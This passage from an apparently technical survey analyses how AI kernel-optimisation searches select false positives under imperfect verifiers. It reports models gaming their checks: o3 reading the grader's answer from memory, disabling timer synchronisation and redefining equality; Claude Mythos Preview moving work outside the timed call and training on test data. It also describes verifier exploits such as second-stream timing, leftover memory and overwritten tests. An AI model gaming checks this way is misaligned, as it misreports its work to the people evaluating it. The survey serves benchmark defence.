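| 2× to 3× | 2% | 0.1% | 95.2% |
| Above 3× | 0.01% | 0.04% | 20% |

Of all accepted attempts, 98.3% are correct, and selecting the first accepted attempt approaches that rate. Under best-of-k, which selects the fastest accepted attempt, the winner is correct 94.6% of the time after 50 attempts, 84.8% after 300 and 36.8% after 3,000, and the rate continues to fall towards 20%. Only one attempt in 2,000 exceeds a 3× speedup, but with enough attempts the winner is almost always one of these.

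Top-score selection can also do better than a pass mark, if the highest scores are reliable. Iyengar tested this on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, combining several automatic judges into one score. On MATH-500, which contains mathematics problems, the top-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when judges only accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring answer was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single judge's verdict.

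The result is hard to forecast because it depends on rare, extreme scores. In a test on software-repair tasks, changing only the assumed distribution of these scores moved Iyengar's forecast from 5 percentage points too high to 7 points too low.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, reached the same limit from a different direction. They used the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct attempts that pass, T, against the share of wrong attempts that pass, F, as the pass mark moves. A very strict pass mark corresponds to the start of the curve, where both are near zero. When the curve starts at the origin, the accuracy of best-of-k approaches

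T′(0)·p / (T′(0)·p + 1 − p),

where T′(0) is the slope of the curve at its start. That slope measures how much more readily correct attempts reach the very highest scores than wrong ones do.

They also proved that extra attempts can't reduce accuracy if the ROC curve is concave, meaning it gets steadily flatter from left to right. An unbeatable exploit breaks this condition. When the pass mark is above the speed of the fastest correct kernel, only exploits pass, so the curve starts with a slope of zero and rises later. The limiting accuracy is also zero. Putting the curve for the 20% task into their exact formula for best-of-k gives the same percentages as the first table above.

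Raising the required speedup in first-accepted selection leads to the same limit. Keeping the first kernel to reach a 100× speedup is therefore no safer than keeping the fastest of a large number of kernels.

Accuracy at small k is a poor guide to accuracy at large k. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for any verifier whose limiting accuracy is below 100%, there are others that behave almost identically up to any chosen number of attempts, but whose accuracy then goes to zero or to 100%. They saw a milder divergence in experiments on school mathematics problems, where two Qwen3 models used as verifiers gave the same accuracy with few attempts but noticeably different accuracies with more.

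### When correct kernels outrun the cheat

Some false positives are slow enough for correct kernels to beat. Copying the reference program into the answer is an easy way to pass, but *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a study of training models to write kernels, notes that it gives a speedup of only about 1×, so any correct kernel that really improves on the reference is faster.

Let w be the probability that one attempt is correct and also faster than the false positives, which for simplicity all run at the same speed. The winner is then false with probability

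(1 − w)^k − (1 − w − q)^k.

With w = 1% and q = 0.8%, the probability of selecting a cheat is 3.8% after five attempts, rises to about 21% after 73 and falls back to 4.5% after 300. More attempts eventually help because they are likely to include a correct kernel that is faster than the cheat.

Whether that happens depends on how much correct kernels differ in speed. *KernelBrain* (2026), which describes a search method for kernels, compared the fastest and slowest candidates that the same model wrote for each task. The fastest was 30.9 times as fast as the slowest for attention, a central operation in language models, and more than 6 times as fast for two other operations, but only about 1.3 times as fast for softmax. A cheat that saves only a little time could therefore easily lose to a correct kernel on attention but win on softmax. Agarwal and colleagues took a faulty softmax kernel for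 their best result even though its speedup was only 1.741×.

Some bugs don't affect speed. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a normalisation kernel that passed the standard check but returned an invalid number when an input was one million. If such a bug saves no time, selecting the fastest kernel leaves the share of false positives the same as among all accepted attempts. The same paper describes a matrix multiplication whose recorded speedup of 4.04× came from reusing the same output memory on every call. Best-of-k would favour this defect because it produced the speedup.

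### What a few fakes do to an average

Benchmarks often report the geometric mean of the speedups, which for n tasks is the nth root of their product. Extreme values affect it less than they affect an ordinary mean, but they can still distort it. If one task out of 100 goes from 1× to a false 374×, the geometric mean rises by a factor of 374^(1/100), or about 6%, while the ordinary mean rises by 3.73. Five such false speedups raise the geometric mean by about 34%.

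The number of false winners grows with k. If q were 0.1% on each of 100 tasks and every exploit scored 374×, five attempts per task would raise the geometric mean by about 3%. With 300 attempts, around 26 tasks would have a false winner and the mean would be about 4.6 times too high. The average speedup would rise steadily with the number of attempts even if no correct kernel became faster.

*CUDA-L1* reports a mean speedup of 3.12× and a median of 1.42× on KernelBench for an AI system trained to speed up kernels. A minority of large speedups pulls up the mean, so it matters whether those results are real. *KernelAudit* (2026) rechecked 64 of the system's published kernels, along with 68 from another system, the AI CUDA Engineer. Of the 132 kernels, 22 passed, 93 failed and 17 were inconclusive. None of the 64 from CUDA-L1 passed. The audit shows that a published speedup is weak evidence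 of a correct kernel, but it doesn't establish that the original speedups were overstated, because hardware and test conditions differed.

Other measures limit how much a single fake speedup can change the overall score. *daVinci-kernel* (2026), for example, reports the percentage of tasks with a speedup above some threshold, such as 1.2× or 2×. One fake among 100 tasks changes this percentage by at most one point, although a fake speedup of 2.1× counts as much as one of 374×.

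Capping the speedup also helps. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) describes a training method that gives no extra reward for speedups beyond 4×, partly to reduce the effect of bad timings. With the same cap in a benchmark, one fake among 100 tasks would raise the geometric mean by 1.4% instead of 6%. The fake would still rank first on its own task, or tie for first.

### Timing noise

Selection also inflates the measured speed of correct kernels, because running times vary slightly even when the code is the same. When Chun submitted identical code twice, the scores differed by up to 1.0%. The fastest of many measurements tends to come from a fast kernel that also happened to run faster than usual.

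If k kernels are equally fast and their timings have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation e, the fastest measured time is on average e·κ_k below the true time. κ_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.16 for five draws, 2.25 for 50 and 2.88 for 300. With 2% noise, the kernel with the best timing out of 300 therefore looks about 6% faster than it is.

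Real differences in speed reduce this effect. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a more general formula. If the true speeds have standard deviation s, and there is no error common to all the measurements, the winner's score is too high by

e² / √(s² + e²) · κ_k.

When s is 10% and the noise is 2%, the inflation after 300 attempts is only about 1.1%. Noise matters most late in a search, when the remaining candidates are almost equally fast.

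Measuring the winner again removes the bias, because the error in the new measurement played no part in the selection. Hu and Tang studied AI systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on unused questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Part of the gap came from using the same questions in every round. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A new timing of a kernel is also unbiased but inexact, so measuring a small gain takes several runs.

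In Chun's search, a program generated 337 variants of the kernels, and four of them won an initial comparison on the device. Only one of the four passed a stricter test, which normally ran the candidate and the current best kernel in 11 pairs and required the average gain to be at least 1.64 standard errors above zero. A kernel with no real gain has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of passing such a test, or slightly more with so few pairs. A search that tests hundreds of candidates will therefore still accept some by luck.

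Requiring a larger gain can reject useful changes. Early in the search, Chun accepted only changes that gained at least 3%, which ruled out most of the useful ones. On one of the kernels, typical single changes gained between 1.5% and 3%.

Noise can also make a speedup impossible to report. *KernelAudit* includes an A/A test, which times a program against itself to see whether the measured difference is close to zero. Of 577 kernels with a result from this test, 394 did not pass, and the audit withheld their speedups.

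Repeated timing does not filter out exploits, because a kernel that skips the work will skip it again and score just as high.

### METR's 2025 study and later results

METR's February 2025 study is an early example of best-of-k with a large k. It used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and o3-mini. o1 got 40 attempts per task instead of 300 because it was eight times as expensive. The attempts weren't independent, since most started from an earlier attempt that METR's software had picked for its speed. Taking the fastest kernel from any model gave a geometric mean speedup of 2.01×. Performance rose with the number of attempts, following a smooth power law.

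Before the runs, METR dropped 45 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, including some that a kernel could pass by reusing an old output, because their outputs barely changed with the input. After the runs, it removed 17 solutions that used CUDA streams (separate queues of work on a GPU) because it couldn't time them properly. METR also inspected solutions by hand and found one more result that was "way too fast". The program had requested a block of empty memory and had apparently received the block where the reference program had just stored the correct answer.

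METR noticed that kernel because of its speed, a method that would miss a fake with a believable speedup. But extreme fakes can't account for the overall result. Only 5.4% of tasks had a speedup of 6.5× or more, and none exceeded 30×. Even if all of these were fakes at 30×, replacing them with 1× would only lower the average from 2.01× to about 1.67×. Smaller fakes and timing noise are harder to rule out. METR counted a task as improved only if the speedup was above 2%, to exclude noise. If 300 kernels were equally fast, the best timing among them would on average stay within that margin only if the noise in each timing was below about 0.7%.

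The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created KernelBench, has since adopted similar precautions. In its update to the benchmark, the lab recommends carefully inspecting any high-scoring output, even one that has passed every automatic check, and comparing its speed with the theoretical limits of the hardware. The lab also found that after it patched known exploits, new ones appeared that were often harder to detect. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that tests a kernel on extra input sizes and extreme values only if that kernel becomes the best of a run.

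AI-written kernels have improved a great deal. METR's agents couldn't adapt FlashAttention 2, an expert-written attention kernel, to new constraints. In November 2026, *Ask, Don't Equip* reported agent-written attention kernels that ran 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention 3 and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention 4, each compared on the GPU generation that the FlashAttention version was designed for. In *JustGoal* (2026), AI-written kernels averaged 0.51 times the speed of expert ones across 12 input shapes with Claude Opus 4.8, and 1.18 times with Claude Fable 5.1.

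As baselines get stronger, false positives with smaller speedups become dangerous. When the baseline is slow PyTorch code, a false positive has to beat real speedups of 2× or more to be selected. The best real gain over an expert kernel may be only 10% or 20%, so a kernel that cheats by skipping a quarter of the work can win without looking suspicious. A timing error of a few per cent is also a much larger share of the reported gain.

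### Lessons from imperfect reward models

Researchers had studied the same problem in language models before AI-written kernels became common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked at reward models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then generated n answers to a prompt, picked the one that a small model scored highest and checked how the large model scored it.

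The true score first rose with n and then fell. It followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far selection has shifted the answers away from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

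Random error alone can't explain the fall. If the small model's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher measured score still means a higher true score on average. Each extra point of measured score is worth V/(V + W) points of true score, where V is the variance of the true scores and W is the variance of the noise. Timing noise likewise exaggerates the winner's speed but doesn't make extra attempts harmful. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unusual answers that the reward model scores wrongly. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

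They also pointed out that their formula might fail if a model actively manipulated its score, which the models of 2022 were too weak to do. The ReLU kernel, with its special case for the exact size used in the test, looks like such manipulation.

A reward model trained on more data can safely be optimised harder. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the true gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons used in training and K is d², the amount of optimisation. Because K is close to ln n for best-of-n, the number of attempts worth making grows roughly in proportion to M. Their theory models the task as picking the best of many normally distributed values from noisy comparisons. That model doesn't fit exploits, because repeated timings of a kernel that skips its work would all give the same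 wrong answer.

As the number of attempts grows, the chance that a rare exploit wins also rises much faster than the inflation from continuous error. With 2% timing noise, going from five attempts to 300 raises the inflation from about 2.3% to 5.8%. For an exploit with q = 0.1% that always wins when it appears, the same increase raises the chance of a false winner from 0.5% to 26%. Gao and colleagues could predict what would happen at 60,000 attempts because their reward models' errors were already visible, and changing smoothly, within the first 1,000. A rare exploit, by contrast, may not appear in a small trial even if it would produce the winner in a large one.

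## How wrong or empty kernels pass the checks

A verifier chooses test inputs, compares outputs, measures running times and enforces the rules of the task. Each step relies on assumptions about the program under test. If an assumption is false, a kernel can pass without doing the task.

| Step | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing inputs | A wrong kernel gives a wrong output on at least one test input | The inputs never trigger the error, or the correct output hardly depends on them |
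| Comparing outputs | A difference within the tolerance is only rounding | The correct values are smaller than the tolerance |
| Comparing outputs | The kernel computed the output itself | The reference's answer is still in memory |
| Timing | The timer covers all the work | The work happens in another queue, or before or after the timed interval |
| Timing | The reference's time is a fair baseline | The reference is slow to begin with, or runs before the GPU has warmed up |
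| Enforcing rules | A program with the right output contains a useful new kernel | The program leaves the real work to PyTorch or another library |
| All steps | The program cannot change the verifier | The program replaces the function that compares outputs or measures time |

*SOL-ExecBench* instead sorts exploits by technique: concurrency, stored results and manipulation of the environment. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), which tests kernels inside working AI software, uses the same three groups. *CANN Bench* (2026) lists much the same exploits for NPUs, another kind of AI chip, so the problem isn't limited to GPUs. Sorting by assumption makes it easier to see what went wrong, because one technique can break several assumptions. For example, a stored answer can pass the output comparison in one program and shorten the measured time in another.

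### Inputs and tolerances that hide errors

The ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged passed because the test inputs were never negative. A verifier can also miss an error when the correct output hardly depends on the inputs. The average of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 is almost always within 0.001 of 0.5, so at a tolerance of 0.01, a kernel that returns 0.5 without reading its input passes however many sets of inputs the verifier draws. METR found KernelBench tasks with this weakness, including averages and loss functions, which measure a neural network's error.

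Programs in *CUDA-L1* exploited the same weakness during training. They stored each result under the memory address of the input, then returned it when a new input appeared at the same address. The new input contained different numbers, so the stored result should have failed, but in a few cases it was close enough to pass.

Very small outputs cause similar trouble. With absolute tolerance a and relative tolerance r, a kernel that returns only zeros passes if every correct value y satisfies

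|y| ≤ a / (1 − r).

At KernelBench's original tolerances, the limit is about 0.0101. METR removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors would also have obscured the signal.

Some tasks have a constant answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of mean(softmax(x)). The n outputs of softmax always add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. A kernel that returns 1/n without reading x is correct for every input, so a verifier should accept it. The flaw is in the task, which rewards algebra instead of a fast kernel.

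Their other example, relu(x − 2), does allow a genuine false positive. The output is zero whenever x is 2 or less, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes if the test inputs never exceed 2, even though it is wrong for larger inputs.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found more such tasks when it revised KernelBench. One averaged everything into a single value and then applied softmax, so its output was always 1. The lab repaired most of the faulty tasks but kept some unusual operations because real networks use them.

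### Answers left in memory

One kernel in METR's study had apparently been given the memory where the reference program had just stored the correct answer. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) found a similar bug in KernelBench's verifier while training a model to write CUDA kernels. The verifier ran the reference first, and the new kernel's output array then reused the memory holding the reference's output. A kernel that computed only part of the output correctly could pass, because the rest of the array already contained the right values.

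In the extreme case, which the Stanford lab lists among common exploits, the kernel computes nothing and passes because the check reads the answer the reference left in memory. More random inputs or a stricter tolerance don't help, because the reference writes a matching answer for each input and the leftover values are identical to it.

This flaw can also produce believable speedups. If running time is proportional to the amount of output, a kernel that fills in half the array looks twice as fast. Many real kernels achieve a 2× speedup over PyTorch, so the speedup alone would not look suspicious.

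This can happen unintentionally. Programmers often reserve an output array without clearing it, since clearing takes time and a correct kernel will overwrite every element anyway. A kernel that does this and misses some elements has an ordinary bug, which the verifier would catch if the block of memory were clean.

### A 104× speedup by accident

*Case Study* (2026), from Wafer, a start-up whose AI agent writes kernels, describes a false positive that combined a memory error with a loose tolerance. The task was to multiply matrices, then apply dropout (which randomly sets some values to zero during training) and softmax. The agent wrote one kernel for all three steps, and the verifier recorded a speedup of 104.89×.

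The kernel ran on AMD's MI300X, which gives each group of threads up to 65,536 bytes of fast shared memory. A row of 16,384 numbers, at four bytes each, used all of it. The kernel also declared two 128-byte arrays, which put it 256 bytes over the limit. AMD's software did not report an error. The kernel launched, read and wrote memory it had not initialised, and returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds.

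The garbage passed because softmax outputs sum to 1, and here that total was spread over 16,384 values. A typical correct value was therefore about 0.00006. The absolute tolerance was 0.001, about 16 times larger, so the check would have accepted almost any array of small numbers.

Wafer's staff became suspicious because the kernel was too fast. The matrix multiplication alone needs about 34 billion multiplications, and doing them in 0.020 milliseconds would far exceed the chip's peak rate. They reran their existing checks, and the kernel passed again. Those checks ran the kernel several times but compared only the timings and discarded the outputs. Comparing the outputs would have revealed the error, because they depended on whatever was in memory and changed between runs.

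On a newer version of AMD's software, the same kernel crashed at launch. The false acceptance rate f therefore depends on both the verifier's code and the software it runs on. An upgrade can remove a false positive, and moving to a machine with different software could bring it back.

The code looks like an honest mistake, although Wafer presents the case as reward hacking. The two extra arrays had the normal purpose of combining partial results from different threads, and the kernel would have fitted if the row had been slightly shorter.

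### Work that the timer misses

The main processor puts GPU work into a queue, called a stream, and carries on without waiting for the result. KernelBench's original timer placed a marker in the main stream before the program ran and another after it, then measured the time between them.

If the program puts its work into a second stream, the GPU can reach the end marker before the work is finished. The output is still correct when the verifier compares it, because the second stream has finished by then. *RealisticTritonBench* shows a wrapper that launches the real computation on a second stream and returns immediately.

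In an early version of *CUDA-L1*, 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) used this loophole, and the overall speedup was 18×. The mean speedup reported later was 3.12×. If the 18× is an ordinary mean and the other 168 programs averaged 3.12×, the 82 must have averaged about 48×.

Programs also use streams legitimately, to run independent operations at the same time, so a program can get a false time without any attempt to cheat.

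*SOL-ExecBench* reports a subtler case involving a CUDA graph, a recording of GPU work that a program can replay with little overhead. The program did not connect its kernel to the stream being recorded. The kernel ran once during the recording and filled the output array with correct values, so it passed the output check. But the recording was empty, so replaying it during the timed runs took almost no time. *SOL-ExecBench* classes this as an exploit, but a programmer could easily do the same thing by mistake.

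A program can also postpone its computation until after the timed interval. Some programs in *CUDA-L1* returned an object that had the right shape but contained no numbers. The computation started only when the verifier compared the object with the reference's output, after timing had ended.

A model can also move the computation to before the timed interval. Anthropic describes an example in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks. In one evaluation, the model had to speed up the training of a language model. It found a function that ran outside the timed call and moved all the relevant computation there, leaving only a lookup inside the timed call. In a separate forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them.

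Anthropic had not seen either exploit in these evaluations before. It excluded trials with such problems from the final scores, and people reviewed every trial with a top score. The card also reports a 399× speedup on a kernel task, higher than the false 374× of the ReLU kernel. Anthropic equates a 300× speedup on that task with 40 hours of human work, so the starting program evidently left a lot of room for real improvement.

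### Lucky timings and slow references

The same system card describes a case in which the code was unchanged and only the measurement improved. At the end of an optimisation task, Claude Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code. Its notes included the phrase "same code, lucky measurement". The code typically ran in about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best.

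That run was about two standard deviations faster than usual. If timing errors are normally distributed, three or four of 160 runs should be at least that fast by chance. The apparent 1.4% gain came from applying best-of-k to the timings of a single program.

A speedup can also be too high because the reference's measured time is too long. According to *CUDA-L1*, the program that runs second usually benefits from a GPU that the first has warmed up. If the reference always ran first, every new kernel would get a small undeserved advantage, so the system ran the two programs in random order.

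A reference can also be slow by design. The reference programs in *SOL-ExecBench* define what a kernel should compute and are written for readability rather than speed, so the benchmark scores kernels against separate, faster baselines. A kernel compared with a slow reference may be entirely correct, but its speedup is misleading.

### Correct outputs without a useful new kernel

A program can return the right output in a correctly measured time and still break the rules of the task. Baronio and colleagues saw this often in early experiments with a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Some programs copied the PyTorch reference, and others reused its code through class inheritance. Others contained a faulty CUDA kernel and fell back to PyTorch whenever it failed.

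A stronger model, QwQ-32B, used a less obvious shortcut. In tasks that chain several operations, it wrote kernels only for simple ones such as ReLU and left expensive ones such as convolutions to PyTorch. The kernels were real and their output was correct, but they didn't cover the operations most worth optimising.

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) identifies six types of exploit, several of which only create the appearance of a new kernel. In one, a library does the computation and a custom kernel then copies the result unchanged. In another, the custom kernel runs but the program ignores its output. A scan that only checks whether the source code contains a kernel would accept both.

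Whether such a program counts as a false positive depends on the purpose of the task. A company that wants a faster network may be happy with a call to a better library, but a benchmark of kernel writing should reject it because it is no evidence of that skill. The selection rule also matters, since a copied reference rarely wins under best-of-k, but first-accepted selection will keep it if it comes first.

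Other programs run faster by making the task smaller. In *CUDA-L1*, some reduced the batch size or the size of the arrays.

Lower numerical precision is harder to judge because it can be a valid optimisation on one task and an exploit on another. A program can convert 32-bit numbers to 16-bit ones, compute with those and convert the result back. This is often faster but less accurate. *SOL-ExecBench* lists this as an exploit, but accepts that some problems don't need all 32 bits and allows the conversion under certain conditions, including tight tolerances.

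Reviewers can't always tell what a kernel does by reading its source code. *SOL-ExecBench* found submissions that stored compiled machine code as a text string and loaded it when they ran.

### Tampering with the verifier

If the verifier runs in the same process as the program it checks, the program may be able to read or change it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes several cases involving OpenAI's o3. One task was to write a fast kernel for prefix sums, the running totals of a list of numbers. The scoring program calculated the correct answer before it called o3's kernel. The kernel searched the memory of the functions that had called it, found that answer and returned it.

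It also disabled the instruction that makes the timer wait for the GPU. The first trick invalidated the output comparison and the second invalidated the timing, so the kernel seemed to produce the correct result almost instantly. The program also contained a real kernel as a fallback for when it could not find the answer.

In another case, o3 redefined equality so that the object its program returned always counted as equal to whatever the verifier compared it with. The object had the right shape and type, but it used only as much memory as a single number and took almost no time to create.

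These exploits were deliberate. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the prefix-sum task followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

METR also found that o3 attempted such tricks in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of METR's software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually attempted an exploit in every run.

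METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there, which made the function easier to bypass and may have drawn o3's attention to the possibility of bypassing it. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and the software around the model was different, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the extra cheating.

METR added different sentences to the prompt of one RE-Bench task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, had almost no effect. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledges that the scenario was somewhat contrived, and o3 may not have treated it as real.

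These rates are not estimates of q, the probability that an attempt is both wrong and accepted, because they include failed attempts to cheat and leave out whatever METR did not detect. METR found many failed attempts when it read every run on the affected tasks. In a trial on runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, METR's two detection methods together found five exploits. Inspecting the highest scores missed two of them, and asking another model to read the runs missed one.

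### How often wrong kernels pass

Zhu and colleagues estimated how much KernelBench overstates correctness. They took three generated kernels for each of the 100 single-operation tasks (KernelBench Level 1) and asked o3-mini to look for flaws and write a test for each one. They checked these tests by hand, then ran them on all the published kernels from the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that improves kernels through evolutionary search. The share of correct kernels was 31 percentage points lower than under KernelBench's own tests.

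If every failure was a real error, q was 31% for this set of kernels. The false share was higher because it counts only accepted kernels. For example, if KernelBench had accepted 80% of the set, about 39% of the accepted kernels would have been wrong.

The study's 31-point gap may not hold for kernels that a model writes on its first attempt, because the kernels tested came from a search that repeatedly built on earlier results. The new tests also targeted problems that KernelBench never checks, such as failures on arrays with other shapes or memory layouts. The gap therefore includes both kernels that are wrong on the task as set and kernels that fail only outside it. A kernel that fails only on other shapes may still be useful to someone who always runs the same shape.

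Zhu and colleagues tested only the kernels' outputs, so their estimate does not cover false timings, which affected about a third of the programs in the early version of *CUDA-L1*.

### Why one flaw can affect every task

Unlike the ReLU exploit, hiding work in a second stream does not depend on the task. The same few lines can wrap a convolution, a softmax or a whole network because the same timer measures all of them, so this one loophole could appear in 82 of *CUDA-L1*'s 250 programs.

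Shared flaws also make a benchmark's errors harder to average out. If each of 250 tasks has an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw, about 12 or 13 will be affected, and rarely more than 20. If instead the code that all the tasks share has a 5% chance of containing a flaw, the expected number is the same, but either no tasks are affected or all 250 are. Adding more tasks makes the fraction affected more predictable in the first case but not in the second.

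Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming tasks, without solving any of them. The benchmark kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but replacing the files inside did not require the password, so an agent could overwrite the tests with one that always passed. In another benchmark, τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because the correct response to some of them was to leave the database unchanged.

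Flaws can also spread between research projects. Baronio and colleagues, METR and *CUDA-L1* all started from KernelBench. If two projects use the same verification code and report similar speedups, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, since both may have the same error. Defences can share gaps too. Wafer took most of its checks from an earlier kernel project, CUDA-L2, and those checks never compared a kernel's outputs between runs.

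## What changes when attempts learn from the verifier

The formulas for independent attempts use a single value of q, the probability that an attempt is both wrong and accepted. But many systems show the model its earlier results, and q then changes during the search. The model may copy an exploit that scored well, or use an error message to fix an ordinary bug.

Let h_i be the probability that attempt i is a false positive, given that no earlier attempt was one. The chance of at least one false positive in k attempts is then

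1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) ⋯ (1 − h_k).

With independent sampling, every h_i equals q and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − q)^k. With feedback, the h_i determine only how soon the first exploit appears. How often it recurs depends on what the system passes on to later attempts.

| Method | What a later attempt starts from | How far a successful exploit can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | The task alone | It doesn't spread |
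| Refinement | Earlier attempts in the same chain, with their errors and timings | Along that chain |
| Evolutionary search | The fastest accepted kernels so far | Through the whole search, and to other tasks if they share an archive |
| Reinforcement learning | The task alone, but with a model that earlier scores have altered | To every task the model works on afterwards |

### One exploit in an evolutionary loop

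Suppose a loop writes four kernels per generation and puts the five fastest accepted kernels so far into the next prompt, from slowest to fastest. Its verifier has the leftover-memory flaw, so a kernel that writes only part of its output can still pass. No correct kernel for this task can exceed 2.5×. With invented speedups, the search might go like this:

| Generation | New accepted kernels | Kernels shown to the next generation |
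|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1×, 1.2×, 1.3× | 1.0× (the starting kernel), 1.1×, 1.2×, 1.3× |
| 2 | 1.5×, 2× (wrong) | 1.1×, 1.2×, 1.3×, 1.5×, 2× (wrong) |
| 3 | 1.6×, 2.6× (wrong), 4× (wrong) | 1.5×, 1.6×, 2× (wrong), 2.6× (wrong), 4× (wrong) |
| 4 | 4.2× (wrong), 8× (wrong), 10× (wrong) | 2.6×, 4×, 4.2×, 8×, 10× (all wrong) |

In generation 2, a kernel with an indexing bug writes only half the array and looks twice as fast. It appears in the next prompt as the best example, so the model copies it and produces kernels that write a quarter of the array and then a tenth. After generation 4, every example in the prompt is wrong, and no correct kernel is fast enough to get back in.

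With independent sampling, the same bug might have done no harm, because a correct kernel at 2.5× would be selected over a false positive at 2×. The loop kept increasing the false positive's measured speedup until no correct kernel could exceed it.

Feedback has less effect on whether the winner is false if no correct attempt can outscore the exploit, even when it first appears. Suppose q is 0.1% until the first false positive, and half of all later attempts then copy it. Over 300 attempts, the chance of at least one false positive is 26%, the same as with independent sampling. But the expected number of false positives rises from 0.3 to about 21, because a search that finds the exploit produces about 79 of them on average. Calculating q from the loop's logs would give about 6.9% per attempt, and using that in 1 − (1 − q)^k would predict a false winner almost every time. Discarding the winner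 also helps less than with independent attempts, since the runner-up is probably a copy.

Feedback can also make the first exploit appear in an earlier attempt. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a verifier reveals which hidden tests a kernel failed, the model could adjust its output to suit those tests without fixing the bug.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, which the Japanese company Sakana AI published on 20 February 2025. The system translated PyTorch programs into CUDA, using summaries of error messages to correct failed attempts. An evolutionary search then made the kernels faster. Each round produced four new kernels from a prompt containing up to five accepted ones, sorted from slowest to fastest. The prompt could also include examples from an archive of kernels for related tasks, so an exploit could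 in principle spread from one task to another.

The report said the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52× on those tasks and speedups of at least 50× on some operations. Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

The Twitter user main_horse examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that the flaw let some kernels skip the correctness check. By 24 February, Sakana had acknowledged the problem in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The statement said the exploit occurred in "a number of cases", while the revised report says "a small percentage of cases". The revised report credits main_horse and says the team has strengthened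 its checks, but it keeps the original headline figures.

The search clearly kept an exploit. The correction omits when the exploit first appeared and how many later kernels copied it, so we don't know how far feedback spread it.

In September, the team ran an improved version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13× (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). When they excluded tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49×. Some of the kernels that exploited loopholes had false speedups of 50× to 120×. False positives don't account for the whole drop, because some of the excluded tasks had slow reference implementations or redundant operations, which let a correct kernel get a large speedup easily.

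A new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input settings and initial states, and measures running time in more than one way. It also covers the backward pass, which computes how to adjust a network's weights during training. The search achieved forward-pass speedups of up to 2.5× on this benchmark.

The new system also uses language models to check kernels for errors before running them. They check eight proposals per round, and the four most promising go on to the GPU. Their accuracy was 82% for compilation, 80% for memory access and 73% for numerical correctness, so they can save GPU time but can't replace the tests. Stricter tests inside the loop correct the final score and also prevent kernels that fail them from becoming examples for later attempts.

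### Kernels tuned to the measured cases

A search can also specialise in the cases the verifier measures. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied this with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 22 tasks for Apple GPUs, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model received the best kernel so far and its speed on every test configuration, such as an array size or a cryptographic parameter. The model then wrote a new kernel, which replaced the old one only if it scored higher. Gallego tested the final kernel on a configuration the search had never run. The instructions required kernels to work for any valid parameters, and nobody asked the models to cheat.

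The 65 completed searches produced 53 wins, meaning final kernels that were at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the measured configurations. Sixteen of them, or 30%, failed to carry over to the held-out configuration, for several reasons:

| Cause | Wins | Example | Measured speedup | Held-out speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned for a measured configuration | 9 | A fast path for polynomials of degree 2 only | 8.14× | 0.90× |
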